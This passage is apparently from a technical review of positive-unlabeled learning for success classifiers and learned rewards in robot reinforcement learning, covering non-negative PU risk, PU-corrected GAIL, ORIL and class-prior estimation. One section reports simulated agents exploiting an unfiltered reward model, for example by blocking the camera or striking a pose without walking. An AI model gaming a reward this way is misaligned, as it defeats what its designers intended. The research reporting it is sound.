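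This balance depends on the agent's successes counteracting the upward push on the examples. If a network can tell the user's photographs from the robot's images, nothing counteracts the push on the photographs. It never weakens, so their log-odds keep growing while every visited state scores near 0. With η = 0.4, a network that scores the photographs 0.999 and all visited states 0.001 has an estimated PU risk of −2.76, compared with 0.22 for the ideal classifier in the mug example. Raising the photographs' score to 0.999999 lowers the estimate to about −5.5, and the estimate has no lower bound. The unbiased correction can therefore make memorization worse than it is under the naive loss, which memorization can reduce only to zero.

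Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, demonstrated the problem by training a network to separate even from odd handwritten digits, using 100 labeled even digits and 59,900 unlabeled digits. The network's estimated risk on the training data fell below zero. Its risk on test data started lower than that of a network trained on 100 labeled even and 50 labeled odd digits, but ended higher.

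Their remedy starts from the fact that a true loss on failures can't be negative. When the estimate of it is negative, the network must be fitting peculiarities of the sample. The *non-negative PU risk* puts a floor under that part of the estimate:

η′ E_p[−log D] + max(−β, E_u[−log(1−D)] − η′ E_p[−log(1−D)]).

The averages are now over the samples, and β ≥ 0 is a small tolerance. Some tolerance is reasonable because training uses small batches. A batch of 64 visited states with η = 0.4 contains about 26 successes on average but could easily contain 20. The subtraction would then remove too much, even if the network had memorized nothing.

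The floor also limits memorization directly. Suppose the success examples all score 0.99, so each would have a loss of 4.61 if labeled a failure. With η′ = 0.4 and β = 0, the visited states must then have an average loss of at least 1.84, which is about what they have if 40% of them also score 0.99 and the rest score near 0. The network can't give the success examples scores near 1 without also giving many visited states high scores. The floor doesn't determine which ones, but the network can most easily raise the scores of states that resemble the examples.

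On four standard datasets, with 1,000 labeled positives each, the non-negative version stopped the overfitting that Kiryo and colleagues saw with the unbiased version. On three of the four, it also beat supervised training on the same positives plus about 250 to 560 labeled negatives. The datasets did not change during training, and the method was given the true η.

The experiments used the sigmoid loss, which always lies between 0 and 1, so even the unbiased estimate could not fall below −η. The floor matters more for cross-entropy, which has no upper limit. The advantage of cross-entropy is that it produces probabilities, whereas an ideal classifier under the sigmoid loss outputs only 0 or 1.

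### One update in each branch

For each batch, the algorithm estimates the loss on failures, r = E_u[−log(1−D)] − η′E_p[−log(1−D)]. If r is at least −β, it takes an ordinary training step on the full PU risk. If r is lower, it takes a step that raises r and leaves out the loss on positives.

Suppose a batch has ten success examples and ten visited states, four of which are successes, with η′ = 0.4 and β = 0. In the first case, the classifier works well and scores all successes 0.8 and failures 0.2. The estimate r is 0.13, so the ordinary step applies. In the second case, the classifier has begun to memorize the examples and scores them 0.99, the agent's successes 0.3 and the failures 0.1. Now r is −1.64, so the algorithm reverses direction. The table gives the total push on each group's log-odds, where a plus sign means upwards.

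| Group | Score, first case | Naive step | PU step | Score, second case | Reversed step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 success examples | 0.8 | +2.0 | +4.0 | 0.99 | −4.0 |
| 4 visited successes | 0.8 | −3.2 | −3.2 | 0.3 | +1.2 |
| 6 visited failures | 0.2 | −1.2 | −1.2 | 0.1 | +0.6 |

In the first case, the examples and the agent's successes look alike, so their pushes act on the same features. These pushes add up to −1.2 under the naive loss, which lowers the score for success, and to +0.8 under the PU risk, which raises it. Failures get the same downward push under both.

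In the second case, the step lowers the classifier's scores for the photographs and raises its scores for the visited states, which narrows the difference the network has memorized. Among the visited states, each failure's score rises by 0.1 and each success's by 0.3. Once r is back above the floor, ordinary steps resume.

Training on the formula with the maximum would not do this, because below the floor the failure term would be constant and have no gradient, while the loss on positives would keep raising the photographs' scores. Kiryo and colleagues therefore added the reversed step, scaled by a factor between 0 and 1, which they set to 1 in their experiments.

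Xu and Denil insert this algorithm into GAIL, with expert demonstrations as the positives and the replay buffer as the unlabeled sample. Divided by η′ and written as something to maximize, their objective is

E_expert[log D] + min(β/η′, E_agent[log(1−D)]/η′ − E_expert[log(1−D)]).

The objective differs from GAIL's in that it weights the agent's term by 1/η′ and subtracts a term that treats the expert's demonstrations as negatives. Xu and Denil's 2019 preprint attaches η′ to the agent's average instead of the expert's, which contradicts the preceding equation and is probably a misprint, so the 2020 version is the better one to implement. The policy still receives −log(1−D) as its reward. Each round trains the classifier on one batch, using whichever branch applies, and then trains the policy on the same batch's visited states. The value of η′ stays fixed throughout, although Xu and Denil point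 out that η should rise as the policy improves.

They also use the same loss with a separate model that has learned to predict reward from states that someone has scored. The positives are those scored states, where the predictions can be checked, and the unlabeled sample again comes from the buffer. D estimates whether the reward model is reliable in a given state. The agent receives the predicted reward if D is above 0.5 and no reward otherwise, which removes the incentive to seek out states that the model has never been trained on. "Positive" here means "reliable" rather than "successful", so η′ is the share of visited states in which the reward model can be trusted.

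### What the correction assumes

The subtraction needs a value for η, which Kiryo and colleagues assume throughout is known. The subtraction also needs representative positives, because otherwise it subtracts the wrong states.

Suppose the camera is perfect and the user's photographs all show the mug with its handle pointing left. The agent succeeds in 40% of visited states, split evenly between "on, handle left" and "on, handle right", so each makes up 20% of the visited states. All of the examples are "on, handle left". The ideal output η′p(s)/u(s) is therefore 0 for "on, handle right", the same as for a failure, whatever the value of η′. Raising η′ above 0.2 only makes the loss for "on, handle left" fall without limit.

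No other method could do better with the same data, because the photographs and the visited states would be identical if the user wanted the handle to point left and regarded every other result as a failure. In that case, η would be 0.2. A neural network might still score "on, handle right" fairly high at first, because it resembles the photographs. But training lowers the score of every such state in the buffer, which works against the generalization the user wants.

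The correction also can't help when an agent succeeds in fewer ways than the examples show. In the earlier example, the handle pointed left in half the photographs and right in the other half, but the agent always left it pointing left. At η = 0.9, the naive classifier scored this success below a near miss, 0.36 against 0.43. Multiplying the odds by 0.9 gives 0.50 and 0.67, so the success still scores lower, although its true probability of success is above 0.99. Because the correction multiplies every state's odds by the same number, it can't change the order of the scores, apart from creating ties at the cap. Any change of order in practice must come from how the network trains.

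Eysenbach and colleagues trace the difficulty to how people collect success examples. To estimate the probability of success from examples, you need to know how often the user visited each state, including the times when the task failed. If a user completes a task by two strategies, you can't tell from the examples alone which is more reliable, because nobody recorded how often the user tried each. People usually assume that the user visited each state as often as the agent does. Eysenbach and colleagues write that earlier work, including VICE, makes this assumption implicitly.

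Their example is a person who puts things away on a shelf at eye level, while the robot mostly works near the ground. High shelves are then common among the examples and rare among the visited states, so p(s)/u(s) is large for them. The robot would learn that high shelves are the better result, although they may be much harder for it to reach. Their alternative is to train the policy for the worst case over all the ways the user might have visited states, which removes the need to assume a particular one.

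The examples must also have the same camera, viewpoint and lighting as the robot's observations. If the photographs are taken at noon and the robot works at night, the ideal score for everything the robot sees is still 0 after the correction. The non-negative version would still require the network to give high scores to some night-time states. These might be the real successes, if the mug's position is what the network most easily recognizes in both sets of images, or they might be frames in which someone left a lamp on. The loss does not favor the real successes over the lamp-lit frames. Taking the photographs with the robot's own camera during its working hours is more dependable.

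### Sample sizes and queried labels

Estimating the failure loss as a difference adds noise, and the noise matters more as η grows. Kiryo and colleagues quote a condition from earlier theory under which PU learning will probably beat supervised learning:

η/√P + 1/√U < (1 − η)/√N,

where P is the number of positives, U the number of unlabeled examples and N the number of labeled negatives. With 80 success images and a buffer of 6,200 states, as in the mug task of Singh and colleagues, PU learning at η = 0.4 has the advantage as long as there are fewer than about 110 labeled failures. At η = 0.9, even one labeled failure satisfies the condition in favor of supervised learning. The condition compares theoretical bounds for classifiers of limited flexibility, so the exact numbers mean little. But it does suggest that once the agent is good, a few labeled failures may be worth more than a large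 buffer.

*Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (Mansouri and Ben-David, 2025) works out how many examples PU learning needs. The number depends on the *VC dimension* d, which measures how flexible a set of classifiers is. If some classifier in the set makes no errors and the positives are representative, reaching an error rate of ε takes roughly d/ε positives and at most roughly d/ε unlabeled examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. The paper also proves that no method can reach this error rate with substantially fewer positives. If every classifier in the set makes some errors, as with the crude camera, ε instead measures the error beyond that of the best classifier. When η is known, both numbers then become d/ε², so halving ε takes four times as much data.

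They also calculate how many positives are needed when the user's examples are unrepresentative, assuming that a perfect classifier exists and that the examples include only kinds of success that the agent also produces. The number depends on a *weight ratio* r. Each group of states has a ratio, its share of the examples divided by its share of the agent's successes, and r is the lowest of these. Suppose the handle points right in 5% of the photographs and in half of the agent's successes. Then r is 0.1, and the number of positives needed is roughly d/(rε), ten times as many as with representative ones. If the handle never points right in the photographs, r is 0 and no number is enough, as in the example above.

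Photographs of situations the robot never encounters are harder to handle. Mansouri and Ben-David show that even if half the examples match the robot's successes, the total sample may have to grow with the square root of the number of distinct states, and that number is enormous for camera images. They offer an algorithm that discards any positive with no unlabeled example nearby, but the amount of unlabeled data it needs grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, which rules it out for raw images. For positives from an arbitrary distribution, their error bound includes a term for the distance between the examples and the real successes, which more data doesn't shrink.

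Not knowing η also weakens the error guarantee. If no classifier in the set is perfect, the best general guarantee is an error rate at most max(η, 1−η)/min(η, 1−η) times that of the best classifier. This factor is 1.5 at η = 0.4 and 9 at η = 0.9. The proof uses a case in which the classifier cannot distinguish between states. The data are then the same whether 10% or 90% of visits succeed, so a method that answers correctly in one case must be wrong in the other. This is a worst case, and methods that estimate η avoid it by making further assumptions about the data.

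These results apply to independent samples from fixed distributions, but a replay buffer holds long runs of nearly identical frames, and its contents change in response to the classifier. For large neural networks, d is also too large for the formulas to give usable numbers. They are more useful for showing how the amount of data needed changes as the examples become less representative or the target error falls.

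Asking a person about some of the visited states can reduce that amount. *Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (Mansouri, Zilles and Ben-David, 2026) studies the case where the person can only confirm successes. When the algorithm asks about a success, the person confirms it with probability ω, and in all other cases the algorithm learns nothing. This is close to VICE with questions, which used only the "yes" answers.

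The algorithm for a known η keeps a list of candidate classifiers and starts by removing those that accept clearly more than a share η of the unlabeled examples. It then queries only examples on which the remaining candidates disagree. Each confirmed success removes the candidates that reject it. The number of queries grows with the logarithm of 1/ε, so halving the error rate adds a roughly constant number of queries, whereas with randomly collected positives it roughly doubles the number of examples needed. The number of queries also grows with 1/ω and with the square of a quantity that measures how wide a range of examples similar classifiers can disagree on.

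If η is unknown, the bound has an additional term proportional to 1/η². Ignoring logarithms, that term is 16 times as large at η = 0.1 as at η = 0.4, so asking questions may help little while the agent rarely succeeds. The proofs also assume that a perfect classifier exists, that no exact state has a positive probability of recurring, and that the unlabeled examples come from a fixed distribution, which isn't true while the agent is improving.

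Questions can also correct unrepresentative positives, depending on which states the system asks about. In the example where all the photographs show the handle on the left, 25 questions about randomly chosen visited states would find about ten successes, five with the handle on each side. An ideal classifier trained with only these ten as positives would give both kinds of success a score of 1. Adding them to the 80 photographs would raise the score of "on, handle right" only from 0 to 0.11, because most of the positives would still be photographs with the handle on the left. Singh and colleagues' system instead asks about the highest-scoring state, so it would never ask about "on, handle right" if that state scored 0.

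## Do agents trained on PU-corrected rewards perform better?

In the original experiments, agents trained on PU-corrected rewards reached higher peak performance than agents trained with ordinary GAIL on two simulated robot-arm tasks, but their performance later declined. Other experiments found smaller and less consistent gains. The cause of the gains is also unclear, because the PU loss both corrects for mislabeled successes and makes it harder for the network to memorize its examples.

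### GAIL with and without the correction

Xu and Denil used three simulated tasks. In "walker", a two-legged figure has to walk forward. In "lifting", a robot arm has to pick up a banana-shaped object from a tray, and in "stacking" it has to put a red cube on a blue one. In both arm tasks, the tray holds the banana and three cubes, so the objects a task doesn't need act as distractors.

The positives were whole demonstrations by an agent trained on the true reward. The classifier received only small camera images, while the policy received the simulator's measurements, so differences between the agents should come mainly from the reward. All episodes in the arm tasks lasted 400 steps, so an agent couldn't gain by ending one early or prolonging it.

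Xu and Denil compared four ways of training the classifier. The first was GAIL as originally published. The second added heavy regularization, using dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training) and random cropping, flipping and recoloring of the images. The other two kept this regularization but replaced the loss with either the plain PU risk or the non-negative PU risk. The table compares regularized GAIL with the non-negative version, and each result is an average over five trials.

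| Task | Demonstrations | Assumed prior, η′ | Regularized GAIL | Non-negative PU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 50 | 0.25 | Near the expert | Near the expert |
| Lifting | 50 | 0.5 | Slower, with a lower peak | Near the expert at its peak |
| Stacking | 200 | 0.7 | Classifier began to overfit at 10 million steps | Below the expert, but far above GAIL at its peak |

On both arm tasks, the corrected agent's performance tended to level off and eventually decline. In their 2019 preprint, Xu and Denil report that the corrected agent beats GAIL on lifting "at convergence" and claim that the PU view largely eliminates GAIL's overfitting. In the 2020 version of the paper, they compare peak performance instead and acknowledge that some overfitting remains. They suspect that the correction works less well here than in Kiryo and colleagues' experiments because the classifier's training data keep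 changing while η′ stays fixed.

To stop training at the peak, a user has to measure true success from time to time. Choosing η′ takes similar measurements, since Xu and Denil searched for it separately on each task. GAIL has no η′ to tune, so a little of the corrected agent's advantage may come from this tuning.

### What the classifiers learned

To find out why GAIL fell behind, Xu and Denil tracked both classifiers during training on the lifting task, with η′ fixed at 0.5. They measured the success probability each classifier assigned to four sets of states: training demonstrations, held-out demonstrations, held-out failures, and states from the replay buffer.

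Both classifiers scored the held-out failures near 0%. GAIL's classifier kept scoring its training demonstrations as successes, but its scores for the held-out demonstrations fell as training went on. The corrected classifier kept both sets of demonstrations at 100%. Both sets came from the same kind of expert, so the gap under GAIL is good evidence that its classifier memorized the training demonstrations, and the PU loss prevented this on this task. The test is weaker evidence of how the classifiers score the agent's own successes, which the reward has to recognize.

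Xu and Denil report that the scores of the replay buffer rose as the policy improved and ended near 0.5, which they describe as correctly approximating the class prior. But they had assumed a class prior of 0.5. They don't compare this value with the agent's true share of successes, although they could have used the simulator's reward to check it.

The loss pulls the average score of the visited states towards η′, whatever the agent has achieved. Even if the agent never succeeds, the floor in the non-negative risk makes the classifier label many failures as successes, which keeps the average near 0.5. So a good agent or a bad one can produce an average near 0.5. The rise during training is more informative because it suggests that the classifier responded to changes in the agent's behavior.

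### The best assumed prior

Xu and Denil also varied η′ on the lifting task and tested each classifier on held-out demonstrations and held-out failures once the policy had converged. The classifier tended to classify everything as a failure when η′ was too low, and classified everything as a success when it was too high. With η′ at 0.5, it classified both sets correctly, and the policy trained with this value performed best.

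The η′ values chosen for the three tasks make it doubtful that 0.5 estimates η, the true share of expert-like states. If the best η′ matched η, it should be highest on walker, where the agent nearly matched the expert, and lowest on stacking, where it fell short. But the search gave 0.25 for walker and 0.7 for stacking. The walker value may mean little, because every method did well there.

Xu and Denil add that the best value depends on the number of demonstrations as well as on the task. The number of demonstrations directly affects the risk of memorization, but it can affect the true η only indirectly, since more demonstrations may produce a better agent and so raise η. This suggests that the search for the best value was partly a way to set how strongly the classifier was restrained.

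### Changed distractors

In another lifting experiment, Xu and Denil used 5 cm cubes as distractors in the demonstrations and 4 × 4 × 8 cm blocks when training the agent. People would hardly notice the difference, but a classifier can use it to tell every demonstration from every state the agent visits, however well the agent does.

The non-negative loss doesn't specify which of the agent's states should score high, as in the earlier case of noon photographs and a robot that works at night. In this experiment, the network apparently scored the states reasonably well, since the corrected agent beat the GAIL agent. That is encouraging for small visual differences, but the experiment covers one task and one kind of change, and the shape of a distractor is unrelated to whether the arm has lifted the banana. A difference that affects how success looks, such as a new camera angle, could be much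 harder to handle.

### Marking where a learned reward can be trusted

The correction worked best in the other use that Xu and Denil propose, where a separate model learns to predict scores from states that a person or a simulator has already scored. The PU classifier then predicts whether the model's score for a given state is reliable, and the agent gets no reward if it isn't.

To collect states to score, Xu and Denil saved an agent at stages of its training, from random movement to mastery, and recorded episodes with their true rewards. They used 50 episodes for walker and lifting and 200 for stacking. They then compared a reward model alone, an *ensemble* that takes the lowest prediction of several reward models, and reward models filtered by a naive classifier or by a PU classifier.

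The unfiltered reward model was easy to exploit. In the walker task, the agent struck a walking pose and stood still. In lifting, it moved the gripper out of the camera's view and was still rewarded after dropping the object. In stacking, it blocked the camera's view of all the objects. The non-negative PU classifier cut off the reward in each of these examples.

On walker, every method with a filtering classifier did well, while the ensemble started well and then got worse. On lifting, the agent with the non-negative PU filter performed about as well as one trained on the true reward, and the others did worse. On stacking, the PU-filtered agent reached the best possible performance, while the agent with the naive filter stopped improving and then got worse. As usual, the naive filter had learned to recognize the scored states themselves, so it withheld reward from familiar-looking states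 the agent reached on its own. With distractors of a different shape, the PU-filtered agent still did nearly as well as possible on lifting.

These results are better than those for corrected GAIL, but obtaining them requires much more information. Fifty lifting episodes contain 20,000 states, each with a true reward, and include many kinds of failure. Someone with only photographs of success has no such data. The classifier also performs a different task, so its performance here doesn't show how well a PU classifier recognizes success.

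### A fixed pool of episodes

PU learning is difficult to test on a replay buffer because the buffer's contents keep changing. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (Żołna, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) avoids this difficulty with *offline reinforced imitation learning* (ORIL), which trains an agent entirely on a fixed set of stored episodes. A reward model learns from demonstrations as positives and a large pool of other episodes as unlabeled data. It then assigns rewards to all the stored steps, and the policy learns to copy the actions that a value function estimates to be better than the policy's own.

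The researchers started with 8,000 stored episodes for each of four tasks with a simulated robot arm. About a quarter of the episodes were successful. They randomly picked between 161 and 298 successful episodes per task as demonstrations and put everything else in the pool. This setup is close to ideal for PU learning, because the pool never changes and the demonstrations are a random sample of the successes, which satisfies the representative positives assumption. Only the prior was doubtful, since they set η′ to 0.5 for every task. They also used the plain PU risk, without the floor.

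The table shows the average return on two of the tasks, with the standard deviation over three runs. The agent earns 1 for each step in which the task is solved, so the maximum return is 400. "Generic regularization" means image augmentation and training the reward model on only half of the pool.

| Reward | Slide | Stack Banana |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for demonstrations, 0 for the pool | 58 ± 10 | 208 ± 5 |
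| Learned, generic regularization only | 173 ± 13 | 232 ± 8 |
| The same, with the PU loss | 214 ± 13 | 257 ± 7 |
| The same, with the opening-frame constraint instead | 224 ± 19 | 178 ± 25 |
| True reward | 312 ± 9 | 300 ± 3 |

The PU loss added 41 points on Slide and 25 on Stack Banana, closing about 30% and 37% of the remaining gap to the true reward. Generic regularization alone did worse on three of the four tasks. This comparison is the cleanest evidence that the PU loss improves a reward, because the policy-learning method and the stored data stayed the same. With only three runs per method, the size of the improvement is uncertain.

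The opening-frame constraint, which comes from *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, doesn't correct any labels. It did as well as the PU loss on Slide but much worse on Stack Banana. So label correction isn't always necessary for a gain of this size, but neither method can simply replace the other.

Żołna, Novikov and colleagues also ran ORIL on nine standard control tasks, where it beat plain copying on five, roughly tied on three and lost on one. They don't report results without the PU loss for these tasks, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the correction itself.

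They also doubled the data for four of the control tasks by adding only episodes from poor policies. This must have lowered η considerably, but they left the prior η′ at 0.5. ORIL's return rose by 10% and 1% on two tasks and fell by 13% and 27% on the other two. A badly chosen prior evidently doesn't ruin the method. The experiment doesn't show how much the prior affected these results, though, because poorer data can also hurt an agent for other reasons.

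*A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (2023) also learns from stored data with a PU-trained classifier. Removing the PU loss significantly reduced performance in some scenarios, which agrees with ORIL's mixed but mostly positive result. The method outperformed ORIL, but the two differ in several ways besides their PU procedures, so the PU procedure may not be the reason.

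### Label correction or regularization?

The PU loss can also act as a regularizer, keeping a network from fitting its training data too closely. Xu and Denil's preprint describes it as encouraging the classifier to classify some proportion of the unlabeled states as successes, while the network's inductive biases determine which ones. A classifier regularized this way might give a better reward even if every label were correct.

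Some of the original results fit this explanation. On lifting, GAIL without regularization failed from the beginning, when the agent had no successes to mislabel, and adding augmentation and dropout was enough to make it learn. The corrected agent then learned much faster than regularized GAIL, even though label correction should help mainly once the agent succeeds. This argument isn't decisive, because the positives were whole demonstrations. An agent that only reaches towards the banana already produces frames like the expert's, so some of its states may be mislabeled long before its first success.

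In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger experiment that compared the PU loss directly with other regularizers. They trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks, five with simulated walkers and runners and five with a robot hand. The classifiers used numerical measurements instead of camera images, and each task had 11 demonstrations.

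*Spectral normalization*, which limits how sharply the classifier's output can change when its input changes, did best overall. Gradient penalties, which have a similar purpose, were close behind, as were dropout and *weight decay*, which keeps the network's weights small. None of these methods changes the labels. The PU loss was among the weaker options when the researchers chose the other settings at random, partly because it needed an unusually low learning rate for the classifier, which would itself regularize the network.

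They also compared the regularizers at well-tuned settings, with 30 runs each. On the four easiest tasks, regularization made little or no difference. Where it helped, several methods usually performed about equally well, and spectral normalization was among the best on every task except the two with human demonstrations, where the PU loss did better.

That exception matters because a user's examples will usually come from people, but it doesn't clearly favor label correction. Orsini and colleagues suspect that classifiers overfit more easily to the quirks of human demonstrations, which would make any suitable regularizer more valuable. They also suspect that some of the human demonstrations of hammering a nail were failures, which would violate the PU assumption that all positives are successes. Two tasks are too few to decide between these explanations.

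The best PU settings are hard to reconcile with the theory. An assumed prior of 0.7 worked well on most of the tasks, although the agents' true share of expert-like states must have varied across tasks and during training. The non-negative floor made results much worse on the robot-hand tasks but helped on the walking and running tasks. Kiryo and colleagues introduced the floor to stop a flexible network from overfitting, so one would expect it to help on the harder robot-hand tasks too. The very low learning rates may have made it less necessary.

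*Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) also describes PU-corrected GAIL as a regularization technique. Its own method applies PU learning to the demonstrations instead, treating them as the unlabeled mixture because some may be poor. This addresses a weakness of the original correction, which treats all demonstrations as equally good. But because the method corrects for poor demonstrations, any gain from it isn't evidence that correcting the agent's mislabeled successes helps.

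On balance, augmentation and dropout alone can't explain the gains, because the PU loss improved on Xu and Denil's baseline, which had both, and on ORIL's baseline, which had augmentation. A stronger regularizer might explain them. Neither experiment compared the PU loss with spectral normalization, and the experiment that did used no images, although memorization is probably worst with images. Oracle Filtering greatly improved GAIL in BabyAI just by removing the agent's successes from the negatives. This is separate evidence that the wrong labels do harm, but it doesn't show that the PU loss helps by undoing that harm.

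### A classifier of reachable goals

Researchers have also used PU learning in reinforcement learning for purposes other than reward. In *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling*, Yang and Pajarinen (2025) use stored episodes to train agents that can pursue many goals. Such methods get more training examples from the same data by pairing stored actions with random goals from other episodes. Many of these pairs are useless because the agent can't reach the goal from where it is.

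The classifier predicts whether a goal is reachable from a given state and action. Goals reached later in the same episode are positives, and randomly paired goals are unlabeled because some of them are reachable too. The assumed prior is 0.5. The classifier's output determines how much weight each combination of state, action and goal gets in training, but the reward still comes from directly testing whether the state is close enough to the goal.

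The weighting often helped. Over ten runs, it raised the average score of one common algorithm, TD3BC, from 32.8 to 49.4 on a task where a robot hand rotates a block. It made almost no difference for another algorithm, MCQ, on an object-pushing task (37.95 against 38.14). It did better than three other weighting methods on all six tasks where they were compared.

These results can't show what PU learning contributed, because Yang and Pajarinen don't test the same classifier with an ordinary loss. The contribution may well be small. The classifier fits an S-shaped curve to a single input, an estimate of how many steps the goal will take. Any sensible loss would rank the goals in the same order, so PU learning can change only where the curve rises and how steeply. A goal's weight is e to the power of the classifier's output, so the most reachable goal can count at most 2.7 times as much as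 the least reachable one.

The published loss also appears to contain a misprint. As written, the maximum would remove the failure term whenever the classifier was working properly, yet the plotted classifier clearly separates reachable goals from others. The formula of Kiryo and colleagues is a better starting point for an implementation.

A false positive also does less harm here than in a success classifier, where the agent would seek it out. Yang and Pajarinen accept false positives because practicing towards an unreachable goal wastes some training, while ignoring a reachable one could leave the agent unable to reach it.

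### Demonstrations and success examples

Nearly all of this evidence comes from demonstrations. Xu and Denil's version of GAIL, ORIL, and Orsini and colleagues' experiments all take their positives from whole episodes. *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* presents a method designed to learn from examples as well, but it uses stored data, so its unlabeled pool doesn't gain new successes as the agent improves. None of these experiments tests the case that the PU view seems to fit best, in which a user supplies pictures of the finished task and a robot keeps adding its own successes to the negatives.

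The benefit of PU correction could be larger or smaller depending on the positive examples. If they are whole demonstrations, every stage of a competent episode can resemble them, so η, the fraction of positives among the unlabeled states, may become large. Often only the end of an episode resembles pictures of the finished task, so using those as positives leaves few wrong labels to correct.

However, a network can memorize a user's 80 photographs far more easily than the 20,000 frames in the lifting demonstrations. Any protection the PU loss offers could therefore help that user more, whether it works by correcting labels or by restraining the network.

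## How can the share of successes be estimated while it changes?

The corrected classifier requires a value for the class prior η, the share of successes among the visited states. This share is unknown and rises as the agent improves. Estimating it from only success examples and visited states requires an extra assumption about what failures look like, and an agent in training can easily violate that assumption. Labeling a random sample of the agent's states avoids the assumption but takes human time.

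### What a wrong prior does

With an assumed prior η′, the ideal output is η′p(s)/u(s), capped at 1. In a state that only successes produce, u(s) equals ηp(s), so the output is η′/η, and no state scores higher. If η′ is less than half of η, every success scores below 0.5, and an agent that earns reward only when D > 0.5 gets no reward.

In the mug example, η is 0.4. Assuming it is 0.2 lowers the score for "on" from 0.92 to 0.46 and the score for "near" from 0.13 to 0.06. If the reward is −log(1−D), the gap between the two states' rewards shrinks from 2.43 to 0.55. If the reward is log D, the gap stays at 1.97, because halving the scores lowers both rewards by 0.69. This equal drop matters only if the agent can change the length of its episodes.

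An overestimate can instead lead the classifier to reward failures. With η′ = 0.5, the method subtracts 45 "on" states from every 100 visited states, but only 39 of the 100 are "on", so the estimated failure loss for "on" is negative. The floor in the non-negative PU risk applies only to the total failure loss, so the negative loss at "on" can cancel a positive loss elsewhere. If "on" scores 0.95, "near" can score 0.5 without raising the total above the floor, and as the score for "on" approaches 1, the score for "near" can too. The agent could then collect the reward by leaving the mug beside the coaster. This agrees with the result on the lifting task, where a high η′ made the classifier accept everything.

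For a threshold reward at 0.5, any η′ between 0.22 and 0.43 works in the mug example. The estimate can be almost as low as half the true value without doing harm, but only slightly higher than the true value.

### Why the data don't determine the prior

Suppose only 20% of the visited states in the mug example were successes. The failures would then have to look "on" 26% of the time, "near" 36% and "far" 38% to produce the same distribution of visited states as the true combination. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021) show in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* that such an alternative always exists, because you can reclassify any portion of the successes as failures that look like successes. More data can't show which account is right, since both predict the same data.

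The data give an upper bound on η, the share of visited states that are successes. The failure distribution can't be negative, so ηp(s) can't exceed u(s) in any state, and η is at most the smallest value of u(s)/p(s). In the mug example, this ratio is 0.39/0.9 = 0.433 for "on" and 3.1 for "near", so at most 43.3% of the visited states are successes.

To get η itself, you have to assume that some successes look like no failure. The usual version of this assumption, *irreducibility*, is that the failure distribution isn't a mixture of p(s) and another distribution. The smallest value of n(s)/p(s) is then zero, so the upper bound equals η. The crude camera violates the assumption because one failure in twenty looks "on". This makes the bound too high by (1 − η) times the smallest n(s)/p(s), or 0.6 × 0.05/0.9 = 0.033.

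That error is small at η = 0.4 but matters more when successes are rare. At η = 0.02, the same camera gives an upper bound of 0.074, nearly four times the true share.

### Four ways to estimate it

Elkan and Noto's estimator suits their single-sample data. In the earlier example, a person labels 100 of the 400 successes among 1,000 visited states. The estimator averages the classifier's output over labeled successes held out of training. If no failure looked like a success, this average would be 0.25, the fraction of successes that the person labeled. Dividing the 100 labeled successes by 0.25 would then give the correct total of 400. With the crude camera, the average is 0.211, so the estimate is 474 successes and a prior of 0.474.

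*Divergence matching* multiplies the success distribution p(s) by a number θ, chosen to bring θp(s) as close as possible to u(s). With the Pearson divergence, a squared measure of distance, the best θ is 1 divided by the sum of p(s)²/u(s) over all states, which is again 0.474 in the mug example. This value is impossible because it implies that successes alone produce 43 "on" states in every 100 visited, when there are only 39. *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2025) describes how du Plessis and colleagues remove this bias with a penalty that rules out any θ for which θp(s) exceeds u(s). The estimate then falls to the upper bound, 0.433.

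*Kernel mean embedding* represents each distribution by the average of many features of its samples. An estimator based on it subtracts an increasing share λ of the success examples' average from the visited states' average. If λ is small enough, the remainder could be the average of some real set of states. In the mug example, λ = 0.5 is too large because −12% of the remaining states would have to look "on". The estimator chooses the λ at which the remainder stops matching any mixture of visited states. According to Garg and colleagues, the best-known method of this kind does poorly with high-dimensional data and is slow on large datasets.

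A classifier can first reduce each image to a single score. Lin (2018), in *A Flexible Procedure for Mixture Proportion Estimation in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, does this and then applies methods that statisticians had developed for testing many hypotheses at once. Garg and colleagues' *best-bin estimation* also works on the scores:

1. Train a naive classifier on part of the success examples and visited states.
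2. Score the rest, which the classifier has not seen.
3. For each threshold, divide the share of visited states that score at least that high by the share of success examples that do.
4. Choose the threshold at which this ratio, plus an allowance for sampling error, is lowest. The ratio there is the estimate.

In the mug example, a threshold that only "on" passes gives 0.39/0.9 = 0.433. A threshold that "near" also passes gives 0.70/1 = 0.70, and one that everything passes gives 1. The estimate is the smallest of these, 0.433, which is again the upper bound. It would equal η exactly if only successes passed some threshold. Garg and colleagues call this a pure positive bin.

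A higher threshold usually excludes more failures but leaves fewer examples to count. Suppose a team holds out 40 of its 80 photographs and 3,100 of its 6,200 visited states. If 90% of the held-out photographs pass the threshold, Garg and colleagues' formula allows a sampling error of up to 0.13 at 90% confidence. If only 10% pass, it allows an error larger than 1, which is useless for estimating a share between 0 and 1. Like the earlier sample-size results, the formula also assumes independent samples, which a replay buffer doesn't provide.

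### How reliable are the estimates?

Garg and colleagues tested the estimators on fixed datasets in which half of the unlabeled examples were positive. The table shows the average absolute error, so an error of 0.1 means a typical estimate was 0.4 or 0.6.

| Estimator | CIFAR-10 photos, two groups | Dogs and cats | Digits 0–4 and 5–9 | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elkan and Noto | 0.192 | 0.226 | 0.080 | 0.120 |
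| Kernel embedding | 0.168 | 0.331 | 0.029 | not tested |
| Best bin | 0.091 | 0.176 | 0.032 | 0.011 |
| Best bin with retraining | 0.026 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

The errors are small for digits and text but can be large for photographs, which are closer to a robot's camera images. The results for Elkan and Noto and for the plain best bin are also optimistic, because the researchers used true labels to decide when to stop training the classifier. With longer training, the network memorized the unlabeled positives as negatives, and the estimates got much worse.

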